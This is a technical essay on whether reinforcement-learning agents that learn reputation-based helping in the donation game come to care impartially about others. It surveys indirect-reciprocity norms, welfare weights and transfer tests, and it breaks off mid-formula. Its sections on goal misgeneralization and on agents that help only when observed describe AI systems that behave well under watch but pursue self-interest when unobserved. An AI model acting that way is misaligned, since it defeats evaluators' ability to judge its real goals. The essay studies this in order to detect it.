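# Can reputation-based cooperation learned by AI agents generalize into impartial concern for others?

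## The donation game, reputation and what impartial concern would look like

Reputation is one of the main explanations of why people help strangers. Someone who helps becomes known for it, which makes others more willing to help them. Biologists and economists have built mathematical models of this mechanism since the late 1990s, and computer scientists now train artificial agents in the same models. Agents rewarded only for their own payoff can learn to help each other this way.

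Such agents have a selfish reason to help, and it is an open question whether they learn anything beyond it. An agent with impartial concern would give everyone's benefit the same weight as its own and would help a stranger even if it could never gain anything in return, whereas an agent that helps only to protect its reputation would not. Where reputations work well, though, the two behave nearly the same way, so we need to define carefully what evidence would distinguish them.

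### The donation game

Most of this research uses the donation game, in which a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. If c = 1 and b = 5, helping costs the donor 1 but raises the pair's total welfare by 4, while refusing leaves both with nothing. A donor who plays only once therefore does better by refusing. But if two players take turns as donor and always help, each gains 4 every two rounds.

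Direct and indirect reciprocity are two well-known ways out of this dilemma. Direct reciprocity means helping someone because that same person may help you later, so it needs partners who meet repeatedly. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because third parties will learn of it and help you later, so it can work among people who never meet twice. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani et al., 2023) describes the two parts of the social norm on which indirect reciprocity depends. An assessment rule determines how observers update a donor's reputation after an act, and an action rule determines whether the donor helps, given the reputations it sees. In the simplest models, a reputation is either good or bad, and donors help the good and refuse the bad.

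Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculated the value of a good reputation in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Suppose that donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and that a player's reputation depends only on its latest act as donor. A player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round it plays, so on average it is a recipient once before it next acts as donor. As a recipient, it receives b if its reputation is good and nothing if it is bad. The advantage of a good reputation is therefore exactly b, or 5 in the example, and a donor gives up 1 to keep it.

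Observers' mistakes make helping less worthwhile. If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ, helping raises the chance of a good reputation only from μ to 1 − μ, so it is worthwhile when (1 − 2μ)b is larger than c. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping remains worthwhile as long as observers err in fewer than 40 percent of cases.

Publicity matters more. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a donation game in which no pair meets twice, before running it with agents built on language models. They proved that when only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, the game has a single equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing its behavior alone), in which everybody refuses to help. When the whole community sees every act, an equilibrium with help exists as long as the discount factor γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in the example.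 A payoff one round from now counts γ times as much as the same payoff today, so a higher γ means that players give more weight to the future.

This result requires that the game have no known last round. Players have no reason to help in a known last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Even with gossip, everyone refusing to help is also an equilibrium, so reputation makes help possible among selfish players but doesn't guarantee it.

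### How an agent comes to have a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions, without being told which to take. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. The policy it learns is a mapping from what it observes to what it does. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way together, each adjusting its policy to raise its own reward.

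Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied the process with a standard method called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(o, a) of the long-run payoff of taking action a when it observes o. In the donation game o could be the recipient's reputation together with the agent's own. After each step the agent moves its estimate toward

r + γ · max Q(o′, a′),

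where r is the reward it just received and the second term is the best payoff it now expects from its new situation o′, discounted by γ. Most of the time it picks the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries another at random.

At first, helping looks worse than refusing because it brings −1 immediately, while refusing brings 0. But helping gives the agent a good reputation, so others give it 5 in later rounds, and the second term adds that later gain to the estimate for helping. Geng and colleagues derived that, under a simple assessment rule that counts every gift as good and every refusal as bad, the policy of helping good recipients is stable when γq is larger than c/b, where q is the chance that a donor can see its partner's reputation. If donors see it half the time, b = 5 and c = 1 require a γ above 0.4.

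Learning to give is hard in practice because a gift affects the donor's own reward only through a long chain of effects. As Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, a gift first changes what third parties think of the donor, then how future partners act, and only then the donor's reward. As is typical in the field, the reward they use is −c for each full gift made and +b for each full gift received, with no term for anyone else's welfare. An agent can therefore learn to help without the recipient's gain ever counting in its training. The trained agent may still value that gain, because its policy is a mapping from observations to acts, and more than one goal can fit the same mapping.

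### The welfare weight

"Caring about others" needs a number before anyone can test for it. Let w be an agent's welfare weight, meaning how much it counts one unit of another's benefit against one unit of its own. It then acts to make

own payoff + w × the other's payoff

as large as possible. Psychologists use the same formula for people. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, write the weight as λ and allow it to be negative, for someone who would pay to do harm.

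A donor with nothing to gain from others gives when −c + wb is above zero, that is, when w is larger than c/b. Its choices at different values of b/c therefore put bounds on its weight, w. Suppose an agent gives in private when b/c is 5 but refuses when b/c is 4. Giving at 5 means w is above 0.2, and refusing at 4 means it is below 0.25.

Qi and colleagues calculate that measuring a weight between −2 and 3 to within 0.1 would take 49 such yes-or-no choices, so they used a slider instead. At position x, the participant receives a fixed sum minus ax², and the other person receives a fixed sum plus 2ax, where a only sets the scale. If the participant gives the other person's payoff a weight of λ relative to their own, the weighted total peaks at x = λ, so picking the position they like best reveals their weight in one answer. Thirty Americans did this for ten people they knew, from family members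 to adversaries, with hypothetical payoffs. The mean weight was 0.86 for the closest person and −0.86 for the most distant.

Those figures reflect more than concern for others. Qi and colleagues note that an interest in reputation and social norms also influences such choices, as does a dislike of unequal outcomes, since many answers clustered at the point where both people received the same amount. With an artificial agent, an experimenter can remove the reputation motive by cutting off every way a gift could benefit the giver. A weight measured while others are watching combines concern with investment in reputation, so the weight has to be measured in private to separate the two.

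Impartial concern means w = 1 for every recipient, which is a demanding standard and a more specific one than generosity. An agent with w = 1 gives whenever b exceeds c, so it gives up 1 for a recipient to gain 1.1. It doesn't give up 1 for a recipient to gain 0.9, because that would lower the total. An unconditional cooperator, which helps every recipient whatever their record, may not meet this standard, since it may give even when c exceeds b. An impartial agent must also stop giving at the same ratio of c to b for everyone, so an agent with a weight of 0.9 toward friends and 0.1 toward strangers is generous but partial.

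Reputation-based help breaks the equality by design. Bogdan (2017), in *Viewing Another Act as You Would Creates Altruistic Desires Towards that Other*, describes a rule from earlier theory under which a person helps when the recipient's reputation r exceeds c/b. Here r serves as the welfare weight. At c/b = 0.2, the person helps a recipient with r = 0.3 but not one with r = 0.1.

People seem to adjust their giving to what they think of the recipient. In *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action*, a 2025 study, participants chose generously in 34 percent of trials when the partner had high merit and low need, and in 24 percent when both were low. When need was high, the figures were 44 percent for high merit and 30 percent for low merit. The effect of merit looks like unequal weighting, but the effect of need may not be, because the same sum can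 do more for someone who has less money. An agent with w = 1 for everyone would therefore also respond to need.

### Why refusing a defector proves little

A conditional cooperator's refusal to help those who never help does not show that it lacks concern for them, because refusal can also serve the general good. In the model of Glynatsi and colleagues, all of the most stable norms allow a good donor to refuse a bad recipient without losing its own good reputation, and the threat of refusal keeps selfish players helping.

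A donor with w = 1 faces a defector, again with b = 5 and c = 1. Helping would add 4 to total welfare, so refusing loses that 4. If the refusal leads the defector, or someone who hears of it, to make one gift they would otherwise have withheld, that gift adds 4 and offsets the loss. Leaving discounting aside, an impartial agent should refuse whenever it expects its refusal to bring about more than one extra gift. This threshold doesn't depend on the values of b and c, because every gift adds the same b − c.

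A donor with w = 0 also refuses the defector, but because refusing saves it 1 and does not harm its reputation. The two agents act differently only when refusing could not change the defector's behavior and no one else would learn from the refusal, in which case the impartial agent gives.

### Four tests in which refusal deters nobody

A transfer test puts an agent in a situation absent from its training to find out what it learned. A situation is useful for testing impartial concern when refusing to help deters nobody and helping earns the donor nothing, because the donor's own interests then differ from the general good.

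The simplest test is an unobserved act, where the recipient is in good standing and no one will ever learn what the donor did. In the games of Lin and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues, the recipient tells others what the donor did, so the experimenter has to prevent both the recipient and any bystanders from reporting it, and make sure that the pair never meets again. The donor also has to be able to tell that these conditions hold, because an agent that suspects a hidden observer may give out of caution.

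Another test of impartial concern is whether an agent helps a recipient who can never reciprocate, perhaps because the recipient leaves after this round or never gets to be a donor. This test works only if observers give no credit for such help, because under indirect reciprocity, third parties who approve of a gift may later reward the donor.

An outsider to the group is a similar case for a different reason. The group's observers do not track how members treat outsiders, and the outsider's own circle will never return the help. The outsider has also broken none of the group's rules, so refusing to help does not punish a violation.

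The last case is an unconditional cooperator, which the agent could exploit safely. It helps whatever happens, so refusing it carries no risk and won't change its behavior. At least one strategy that agents learn readily would fail here. In repeated games between the same two players, the agents of Geng and colleagues robustly learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which helps if both players made the same choice in the last round and refuses if their choices differed. Suppose such an agent once refuses a partner who always helps. Their choices then differ in every round, so the agent keeps refusing until some accident interrupts the pattern.

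Some norms count helping a recipient with a bad reputation as a bad act, and in simulations by Schmid and colleagues, one of these norms often gave unconditional cooperators a bad reputation. Publicly refusing to help such a cooperator might deter others from helping defectors, so this test has to offer the chance to exploit the cooperator where the community can't see.

The table compares two agents at b = 5 and c = 1. One has w = 0 and helps only for the sake of its reputation, and the other has w = 1 for everyone. The first two rows cover the situations in a typical training run.

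| Situation | Reputation seeker (w = 0) | Impartial helper (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training: observed act, recipient in good standing | gives | gives |
| Training: observed act, known defector whom refusal would deter | refuses | refuses |
| Test: unobserved act | refuses | gives |
| Test: recipient who can never repay, no credit from observers | refuses | gives |
| Test: outsider to the group | refuses | gives |
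| Test: unconditional cooperator, safe to exploit | refuses | gives |

An experimenter who looked only at the first two rows could collect a million rounds and learn nothing about which agent was which.

Giving in all four tests is weak evidence of impartiality if b/c never changes. At b/c = 5, an agent that puts any weight above 0.2 on each recipient's benefit will give in all four. The experimenter has to lower b toward c and see whether the agent keeps giving, and whether it stops at the same point for the outsider as for the neighbor.

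Changing the cost c relative to the benefit b also helps identify a third kind of agent that the table leaves out. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes several motives that would produce identical behavior in training, including a collection of narrow aims that happened to work there. In the donation game, that might be the rule "give to anyone in good standing". An agent with this rule gives in the unobserved test but has no concern for anybody. Because the rule ignores b and c, the agent would also give when doing so costs it 1 and benefits the recipient by only 0.9.

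### Goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, a closely related problem in machine learning, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, stressed that this can happen even when the designers have specified the goal correctly.

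Their best-known example is a video game in which an agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent skillfully avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ignored it.

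Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explained why so few levels can matter. Pursuing the wrong goal reduces the agent's reward in some situations but not in others. If the situations where it reduces reward are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal can still get almost the best possible score, and ordinary training may stop there. In their experiments, training that sought out the situations where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score was more robust.

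The four tests can reveal which goal an agent has learned, but adding them to training would not help the way moving the coin did. The agent still earned 10 points for reaching the coin wherever it was. An unobserved gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and brings nothing back, so an agent trained on unobserved gifts, with its own payoff as its reward, learns to stop giving them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that their method needs a reliable reward for the true goal in such rare situations.

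A reputation seeker has learned what its reward measured, so strictly speaking it has not misgeneralized. If its designers wanted impartial concern, they chose the wrong reward, a mistake the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. An impartial helper would have departed from its training by learning a broader goal than the one rewarded, though its designers might be glad it did.

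Rewarding behavior more carefully may not settle the matter either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training that relies only on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would accept earns the same marks as an honest one. The theorem does not cover concern for others, but rewarding concerned behavior raises a similar difficulty.

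*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence that agents' behavior in unfamiliar situations is systematic rather than random. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. They used some of the pairs to fit a single score for each object. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

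Brown and Young also found that agents kept the values they learned in the first stage through the second stage, even when that stage no longer rewarded them. An agent that gives in any of the four tests may therefore have learned to give in the reputation game or in earlier training. To find out which, the experimenter needs to run the same tests on a copy of the agent that never played the game.

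## How social norms decide who gets help

An agent that helps only to protect its reputation will help whoever its observers reward it for helping, so who receives help depends on the assessment rule. Under some rules, a selfish donor gains by helping a person with a bad reputation, while under others, doing so gives the donor a bad reputation too. The examples here keep b = 5 and c = 1 unless otherwise stated.

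### Image scoring, standing and stern judging

The simplest rule is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. Observers count every gift as good and every refusal as bad, whoever the recipient was. Under the standing rule, a refusal counts as bad only if the recipient was good. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) explains that stern judging works like standing, except that helping a bad recipient also makes the donor bad.

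| What the donor does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

All three usually go with the same action rule, which is to help the good and refuse the bad. Under image scoring, though, a donor has no reason to follow it. A good donor that refuses a bad recipient saves 1 but loses a good reputation worth 5, so it does better to help. The recipient's reputation doesn't affect the donor's future, and *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) points out that a donor would help some recipients and refuse others only if it were exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. Selfish donors that value their reputation would help everyone. But once everyone helps everyone,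 a bad reputation has no consequences, so donors no longer have a reason to help.

Mistakes make this worse. Suppose Ann means to help someone but fails, and observers mark her as bad. Carl refuses to help Ann, as the action rule requires, and is marked bad too. Dana then refuses Carl and is also marked bad. In the words of *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016), "a bad image is contagious". *A tale of two defectors* showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors, whereas standing can. Under standing, Carl remains good after refusing Ann, so Dana does not refuse him.

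### How often donors must know a reputation

A bad reputation only hurts if donors know about it. Let q again be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that donors refuse recipients they know to be bad but help everyone else, including people they know nothing about. A good player then receives b every time it is a recipient. A bad player receives b only when the donor is ignorant, so it gets (1 − q)b on average. The difference is qb, which is what a good reputation is now worth, and keeping it costs c. Helping therefore pays when qb is larger than c, which is the condition that Geng and colleagues found for learning agents, with discounting left out:

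q > c/b.

In the example, donors do better by helping only if they know the recipient's reputation more than 20 percent of the time. A good reputation is worth 2.5 if they know it half the time, so they do better by helping, but only 0.5 if they know it a tenth of the time, so they do better by refusing. When help is less valuable, say b = 1.25, they need to know reputations more than 80 percent of the time.

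Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, derived this condition for a model in which observers, too, may not know who the recipient is. A similar condition applies when the donor's act may go unnoticed. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, found that honest players' ability to resist occasional cheats depends on a condition like Hamilton's rule, the biological principle that animals help relatives when relatedness times b exceeds c. In their condition, the chance of discovery replaces relatedness.

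Errors raise the bar further. For stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues give the exact requirement that b/c be larger than

1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − e)(1 − 2μ)],

where ε is the chance that a refusal looks like help, e is the chance that a donor fails to give as intended, and μ is again the chance of a wrong reputation. If all three are 5 percent, b/c must exceed about 1.23. If all three are 20 percent, it must exceed 2.6.

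Nakamura and Masuda tested all eight possible action rules and found that only one could sustain cooperation, which was to help good and unknown recipients and refuse bad ones. Under several of the norms that supported this rule, donors who refused an unknown recipient got a bad reputation. Selfish donors therefore help strangers who have no record, because they would lose more by refusing than by helping.

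### The leading eight

An assessment rule can also take the donor's own reputation into account. It then covers eight cases, because the donor and recipient may each be good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse. Each case has two possible verdicts, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. An action rule covers four cases, so there are 16 action rules and 4,096 pairs of assessment and action rules. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched through these pairs in the mid-2000s and found eight norms, known as the leading eight, that sustain nearly full cooperation and resist every rare deviation when reputations are public.

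These norms share five of the eight verdicts. Four of these are that helping a good recipient makes a donor good and refusing one makes a donor bad, whether the donor was good or bad before. The fifth is that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The other three verdicts can each go either way, which gives eight norms (2³). The table uses Glynatsi and colleagues' names for them.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
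|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad |

All three free verdicts concern bad recipients, who are rare when everyone follows the norm and mistakes are few. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in three-player games where each player can contribute to a common pool. The 128 best norms in these games share five verdicts and differ in seven. Selection has little effect on what a norm prescribes in situations that rarely occur.

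The free verdicts still matter to anyone with a bad reputation. Under norms such as L3, a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good and loses only the 1 unit of payoff given away. Under stern judging the donor loses 6, because helping also forfeits a good reputation worth 5. A selfish donor doesn't help in either case. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta compared strategies at b/c values from 1.2 to 3, and in every stable strategy, good players never helped bad players.

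In groups, even good players can be denied help. Wei and colleagues found that the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt" underlies all 128 norms. A good player who meets one good and one bad partner contributes nothing, so the good partner gets no help either.

It is less clear how people judge someone who refuses to help a bad recipient. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports scenario experiments in which participants considered such refusals neither good nor bad, and withheld judgment. Yamamoto and colleagues see this as a departure from theory, which requires observers to approve of these refusals. But if withholding judgment means leaving the donor's reputation unchanged, the result matches L7, under which a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good and a bad one stays bad.

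### Why unconditional cooperators let defectors in

None of the leading eight norms requires donors to help everyone. If donors always helped, reputations would have no effect, and a player who stopped helping would save c and lose nothing. A population in which some players help unconditionally and others check reputations first also becomes vulnerable to players who stop helping, but more slowly.

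If everyone follows simple standing and nobody makes mistakes, every player has a good reputation and helps, so each earns 4 for every two rounds, one as donor and one as recipient. An unconditional cooperator who joins them behaves the same way and earns the same 4, so the share of unconditional cooperators can grow by chance. In *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2023) describe how defectors invade once that share is large enough.

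Let x be the share of unconditional cooperators. A defector whom everyone knows to be bad receives help only from them, so it earns 5x every two rounds. The others still earn 4 while defectors are rare, so defectors do better once x exceeds 0.8. To prevent this in general, players who check reputations must make up more than c/b of the population. The threshold for q is the same because, in both cases, a donor who refuses a good recipient must have more than a c/b chance of losing help later.

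Occasional mistakes protect these populations by keeping unconditional cooperators from spreading. If 5 percent of players have a bad reputation at any time, someone who refuses to help them saves 0.05 every two rounds compared with someone who helps everyone. Most models rely on this small advantage, and Sasaki and colleagues call errors "a sort of necessary evil" in the theory.

Unconditional cooperators fail partly because they give up some of their own payoff to help when others don't, and partly because they help even defectors, which shields defectors from the consequences of refusing to help.

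### When observers judge for themselves

So far, we have assumed that everyone agrees on who is good, but in most real communities people form their own opinions and sometimes get things wrong. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) analyzes what happens to the leading eight when each observer judges privately and makes independent mistakes.

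Stern judging works very well when reputations are public but does worst when they are private. Suppose Ann helps Ben, whom Carl considers good and Dana mistakenly considers bad. Carl now approves of Ann and Dana disapproves. When someone later helps Ann, Carl and Dana disagree about that person too. Disagreements spread this way from a single mistake until, on average, only half the other players consider a player good. Players then help each other at most half the time, and because they can no longer tell each other from defectors, defectors always invade.

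Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, Carl and Dana would both approve of Ann, because a good donor who helps stays good whatever the recipient's reputation. Their disagreement therefore doesn't spread, and cooperation remains close to complete. But unconditional cooperators can invade under these norms. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki show that when mistakes are rare, the norms are stable only if b/c lies between 1 and 2.

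A rough count for simple standing gives the same limit. Suppose each observer gets a small share m of judgments wrong. An unconditional cooperator looks bad to an observer only when that observer makes a mistake, which happens a share m of the time. A player who checks reputations is misjudged as often, but in a share m of its turns as donor it also refuses someone whom it alone has misjudged, and nearly everyone then considers it bad. It therefore looks bad about 2m of the time and loses about mb more in help than the unconditional cooperator does. Its refusals save it about 2mc. The unconditional cooperator does better when mb is larger than 2mc, which means when b is more than twice c.

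At b/c = 5, unconditional cooperators spread under exactly the norms that tolerate helping bad recipients, and they make it easier for defectors to spread. L2 and L5 work better because a good donor who helps a bad recipient gets a bad reputation, which lets observers identify unconditional cooperators. A bad donor who helps anyone gets a good reputation, which limits how far disagreements spread. Under these two norms, cooperation settles at roughly 80 percent when mistakes are rare.

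Finer reputation scores also help cooperation survive errors. In a 2023 model by Schmid and colleagues, each act moves a donor's score up or down by one on a scale such as −5 to 5, and anyone at zero or above counts as good, so a single misjudgment rarely turns a good player into a bad one. Under four of the leading eight norms, players cooperated well above 75 percent of the time even when observers misread 10 percent of acts.

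### How much generosity survives

Observers could also make up for errors by forgiving. In a model by Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, players judge others by their latest act alone and consider someone good with probability g even after a refusal. For a large population that relies on indirect reciprocity, their formula for the most generosity that full cooperation can tolerate comes to

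g = 1 − c / [(1 − 2ε)b],

where ε is the chance that an observer misreads an act. With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 5 percent, players can forgive up to 78 percent of refusals. With b = 1.5 they can forgive only 26 percent. Without errors the limit is 1 − c/b, which again leaves a chance of c/b that refusing costs the donor its reputation.

That high level of forgiveness when help is valuable doesn't carry over to the leading eight norms. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested two kinds of generosity by simulating populations of 90 players, divided equally among followers of a leading-eight norm, unconditional cooperators and defectors. With 5 percent perception errors, followers of the L1 norm considered each other bad 11.6 percent of the time and considered defectors good 7.5 percent of the time.

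When observers also forgave 5 percent of the acts they would otherwise have condemned, both figures got worse, rising to 12.5 and 13.9 percent. An observer who forgives a defector disagrees with one who doesn't, and then condemns anyone who refuses to help that defector. Observers forgave at random and independently, so their generosity added another source of error.

Occasionally helping people with a bad reputation, while judging them as strictly as before, did less harm. It slightly lowered the share of L1 followers who had a bad reputation among other L1 followers, from 11.6 to 10.9 percent. When strategies could evolve, this generosity helped in a few cases but never led to full cooperation. Generosity toward people with a bad reputation therefore survives best where observers use simple rules to judge others or coordinate their forgiveness.

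### A recipient who can never give

A harder case for reputation-based help is a recipient who can never help anyone. A selfish donor may still gain by helping her, because third parties repay the help.

A player who never has to act as a donor keeps the reputation she starts with. If it is good, selfish donors will help her for the rest of her life, because under all of the leading eight norms a donor who refuses her becomes bad and loses 5, while one who helps her loses 1 and stays good. If it is bad, she cannot repair it, because a bad player recovers by helping a good one.

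More often, her turn to give does come and she gives nothing. Observers who don't know that she is unable to help record a refusal, and she becomes bad. What happens next depends on the norm:

- Under image scoring, a donor who helps her still earns a good reputation. She would do well if donors simply followed their interests, but the action rule that goes with image scoring tells them to refuse her.
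- Simple standing lets a good donor stay good either way, so helping her costs 1 and brings nothing back.
- Under stern judging, helping her costs the donor 6, including the lost reputation.

In the last case, even an impartial agent, which counts everyone equally, would have no reason to help her in public. She gains 5, her helper loses 6, and the person who later refuses the helper saves 1, so the total is zero.

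Her chances of recovery depend on how observers judge a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient, which is one of the free verdicts. Under L3 to L6, that donor becomes good, so if a tenth of the people she fails to help are bad, observers will consider her good after about a tenth of her turns. Under the other four norms, she stays bad forever unless observers make a mistake. L3 to L6 also let real defectors recover this way, because observers can't tell them apart from her.

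Biologists call people in her position "phenotypic defectors", meaning individuals who cannot help others, whatever strategy they inherited. Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999) added them to the image-scoring model in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*. In that model, a donor with strategy k helps recipients whose score is at least k. *A mechanism of Individualistic Indirect Reciprocity with internal and external dynamics* (2021) recounts that Lotem and colleagues gave phenotypic defectors k = 7, which is higher than any score a recipient can reach. Their offspring don't inherit this value, so selection cannot remove it, and some members of each new generation will be unable to help.

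In simulations of image scoring reported in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, players with randomly assigned partners cooperated 52 percent of the time. Adding phenotypic defectors, who are unable to cooperate, increased cooperation among the other players. Letting players choose their partners had a much larger effect, raising the cooperation rate to 96 percent.

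The reason is clearest under the standing norm. If a tenth of the population cannot give and observers consider them bad, an unconditional cooperator loses 0.1 more every two rounds than a player who refuses to help them. This disadvantage keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading by chance, so defectors can't invade by exploiting them. The people who can never help therefore protect cooperation while receiving no help from it.

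Observers could instead try to excuse those who really can't give. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) examines when that works. In its model, some people face a hardship that makes contributing to a joint effort not worthwhile, and others pretend to. Partners then decide whether to trust each person, which means giving up 1 unit of payoff in the hope of getting 2 back. Under a flexible norm, partners trust people who appear to have had a good excuse, while under a rigid norm they trust only those who contributed.

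The flexible norm lasts only if the share of excused people who would return the favor is at least c/b, which is one half here. Suppose a fifth of people face real hardship and 60 percent of all people would return a favor when trusted. If 20 percent of those not facing hardship would shirk and a tenth of these shirkers are wrongly excused, 56 percent of excused people would return the favor and the norm holds. If 30 percent would shirk and 40 percent of them are excused, the figure drops to 41 percent and only the rigid norm can work.

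Even the flexible norm excuses people because they will probably repay later. If everyone knew that someone could never repay, a selfish partner in this model would not trust her, however good her excuse.

### Stable norms that help the powerless, and stable norms that don't

If a community could recognize people who are unable to give, it might adopt a norm specifically for them. Suppose a tenth of the population is visibly and reliably labeled "unable". Observers treat giving to these people as good and refusing them as bad, and follow the standing norm in all other cases. A good reputation is now worth 4.5 instead of 5, because one donor in ten has nothing to give. A donor who refused an unable recipient would save 1 but lose 4.5, so selfish donors help and the norm is stable.

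If observers ignored how donors treated unable recipients, not helping those recipients would also be stable, because no single donor would gain by starting to help.

Neither norm requires donors to care about anybody. Helping the unable produces more total welfare, but those who can give earn slightly more when donors refuse. When donors help, those who can give earn 3.5 every two rounds, and the population as a whole averages 3.6. When donors refuse, those who can give earn 3.6, but the average falls to 3.24.

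Besides the leading eight, Glynatsi and colleagues list sixteen norms that sustain full cooperation when b is more than twice c. Under these norms, bad donors refuse to help good recipients until observers restore the donors' reputation. Under 12 of the 128 group norms that Wei and colleagues identified, a population cooperates if enough members start with good reputations. If too few do, nearly everyone ends up with a bad reputation.

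Players may not find the stable norms that would serve them best. Pal and colleagues also studied generalized reciprocity, in which people who have received help pass it on to someone else. Full cooperation can be an equilibrium under this kind of reciprocity, but when the researchers restricted simulated populations to it and let them learn by imitation, the populations mostly ended up refusing to help. A stable norm can last once everyone follows it, but whether agents would ever arrive at one that includes the powerless depends on where they start and how they learn.

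## What reinforcement learning agents learn when reputation pays

Reinforcement learning agents have to learn from their own payoffs that a good reputation is valuable. Early agents mostly failed to learn this, so researchers added cooperative partners or extra rewards. Several systems from 2026 learn to help from the game's payoffs alone, but they also learn to help less where doing so goes unpunished. As before, b = 5 and c = 1 unless otherwise stated.

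### The credit problem

The reward for a gift comes only later and through third parties. To learn to give, an agent has to connect the gift with that reward. Machine learning researchers call this kind of problem credit assignment.

At the start of training, agents may gain nothing by helping. Helping raises an agent's reward only if more than c/b of donors, or one fifth, check reputations. If Ann joins a population where nobody checks them yet, she correctly learns that giving is a waste. The others learn the same thing, so reputations never start to matter.

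Even when enough donors do pay attention, Ann may be unable to learn that giving benefits her later. In Q-learning, a later gain raises the agent's estimate of the value of helping only through its next observation, o′. If Ann sees recipients' reputations but not her own, her next observation looks the same whether she gave or refused, so Q-learning doesn't credit her gift with any later gains.

A gift also affects more than one later interaction. If Ann gives to Ben, his report changes how Carl treats Ann. Under a norm like stern judging, it also changes what others think of Carl for helping her, and therefore how Ann should treat Carl when they next meet. Lin and colleagues call this the influence attribution problem. They argue that methods which learn only from sampled payoffs treat these delayed effects as noise, and often settle on a constant policy that gives everyone the same amount,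 which was often close to zero in their experiments.

### Early agents needed cooperative partners or extra rewards

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested Q-learning agents in conditions that seemed ideal for cooperation. Ten agents met in random pairs, and each chose whether to help the other. A central observer applied the stern judging norm with almost no mistakes, and each agent's reward was its own payoff. Evolutionary models predict about 70 percent cooperation in this setting, but the learning agents cooperated hardly more than they did under an uninformative norm that gave everyone a bad reputation. Even with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, they reached only about 40 percent cooperation.

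The learning agents reliably came to cooperate once 20 percent of the population were "seeds", agents with a fixed policy of helping only partners with good reputations. The credit problem may explain this threshold. With two seeds among ten agents, a learner meets a seed in two of every nine encounters, so a good reputation is worth about 1.1, slightly more than the 1 given up to earn it. With one seed, it is worth only about 0.56.

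The learners came to cooperate conditionally, as their reward would lead us to expect. Like the seeds, they helped partners with good reputations and refused those with bad ones. Helping everyone was not stable, because under stern judging anyone who helps a partner with a bad reputation gets one too.

Anastassacos and colleagues also tried an "introspective" reward, which mixes an agent's actual payoff with the payoff its policy would earn against a copy of itself. Let s be the share of the reward that comes from the copy. An agent that helps its copy earns b − c there, and one that refuses earns nothing. If the agent treats real partners the same way, helping is worth

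s(b − c) − (1 − s)c = sb − c

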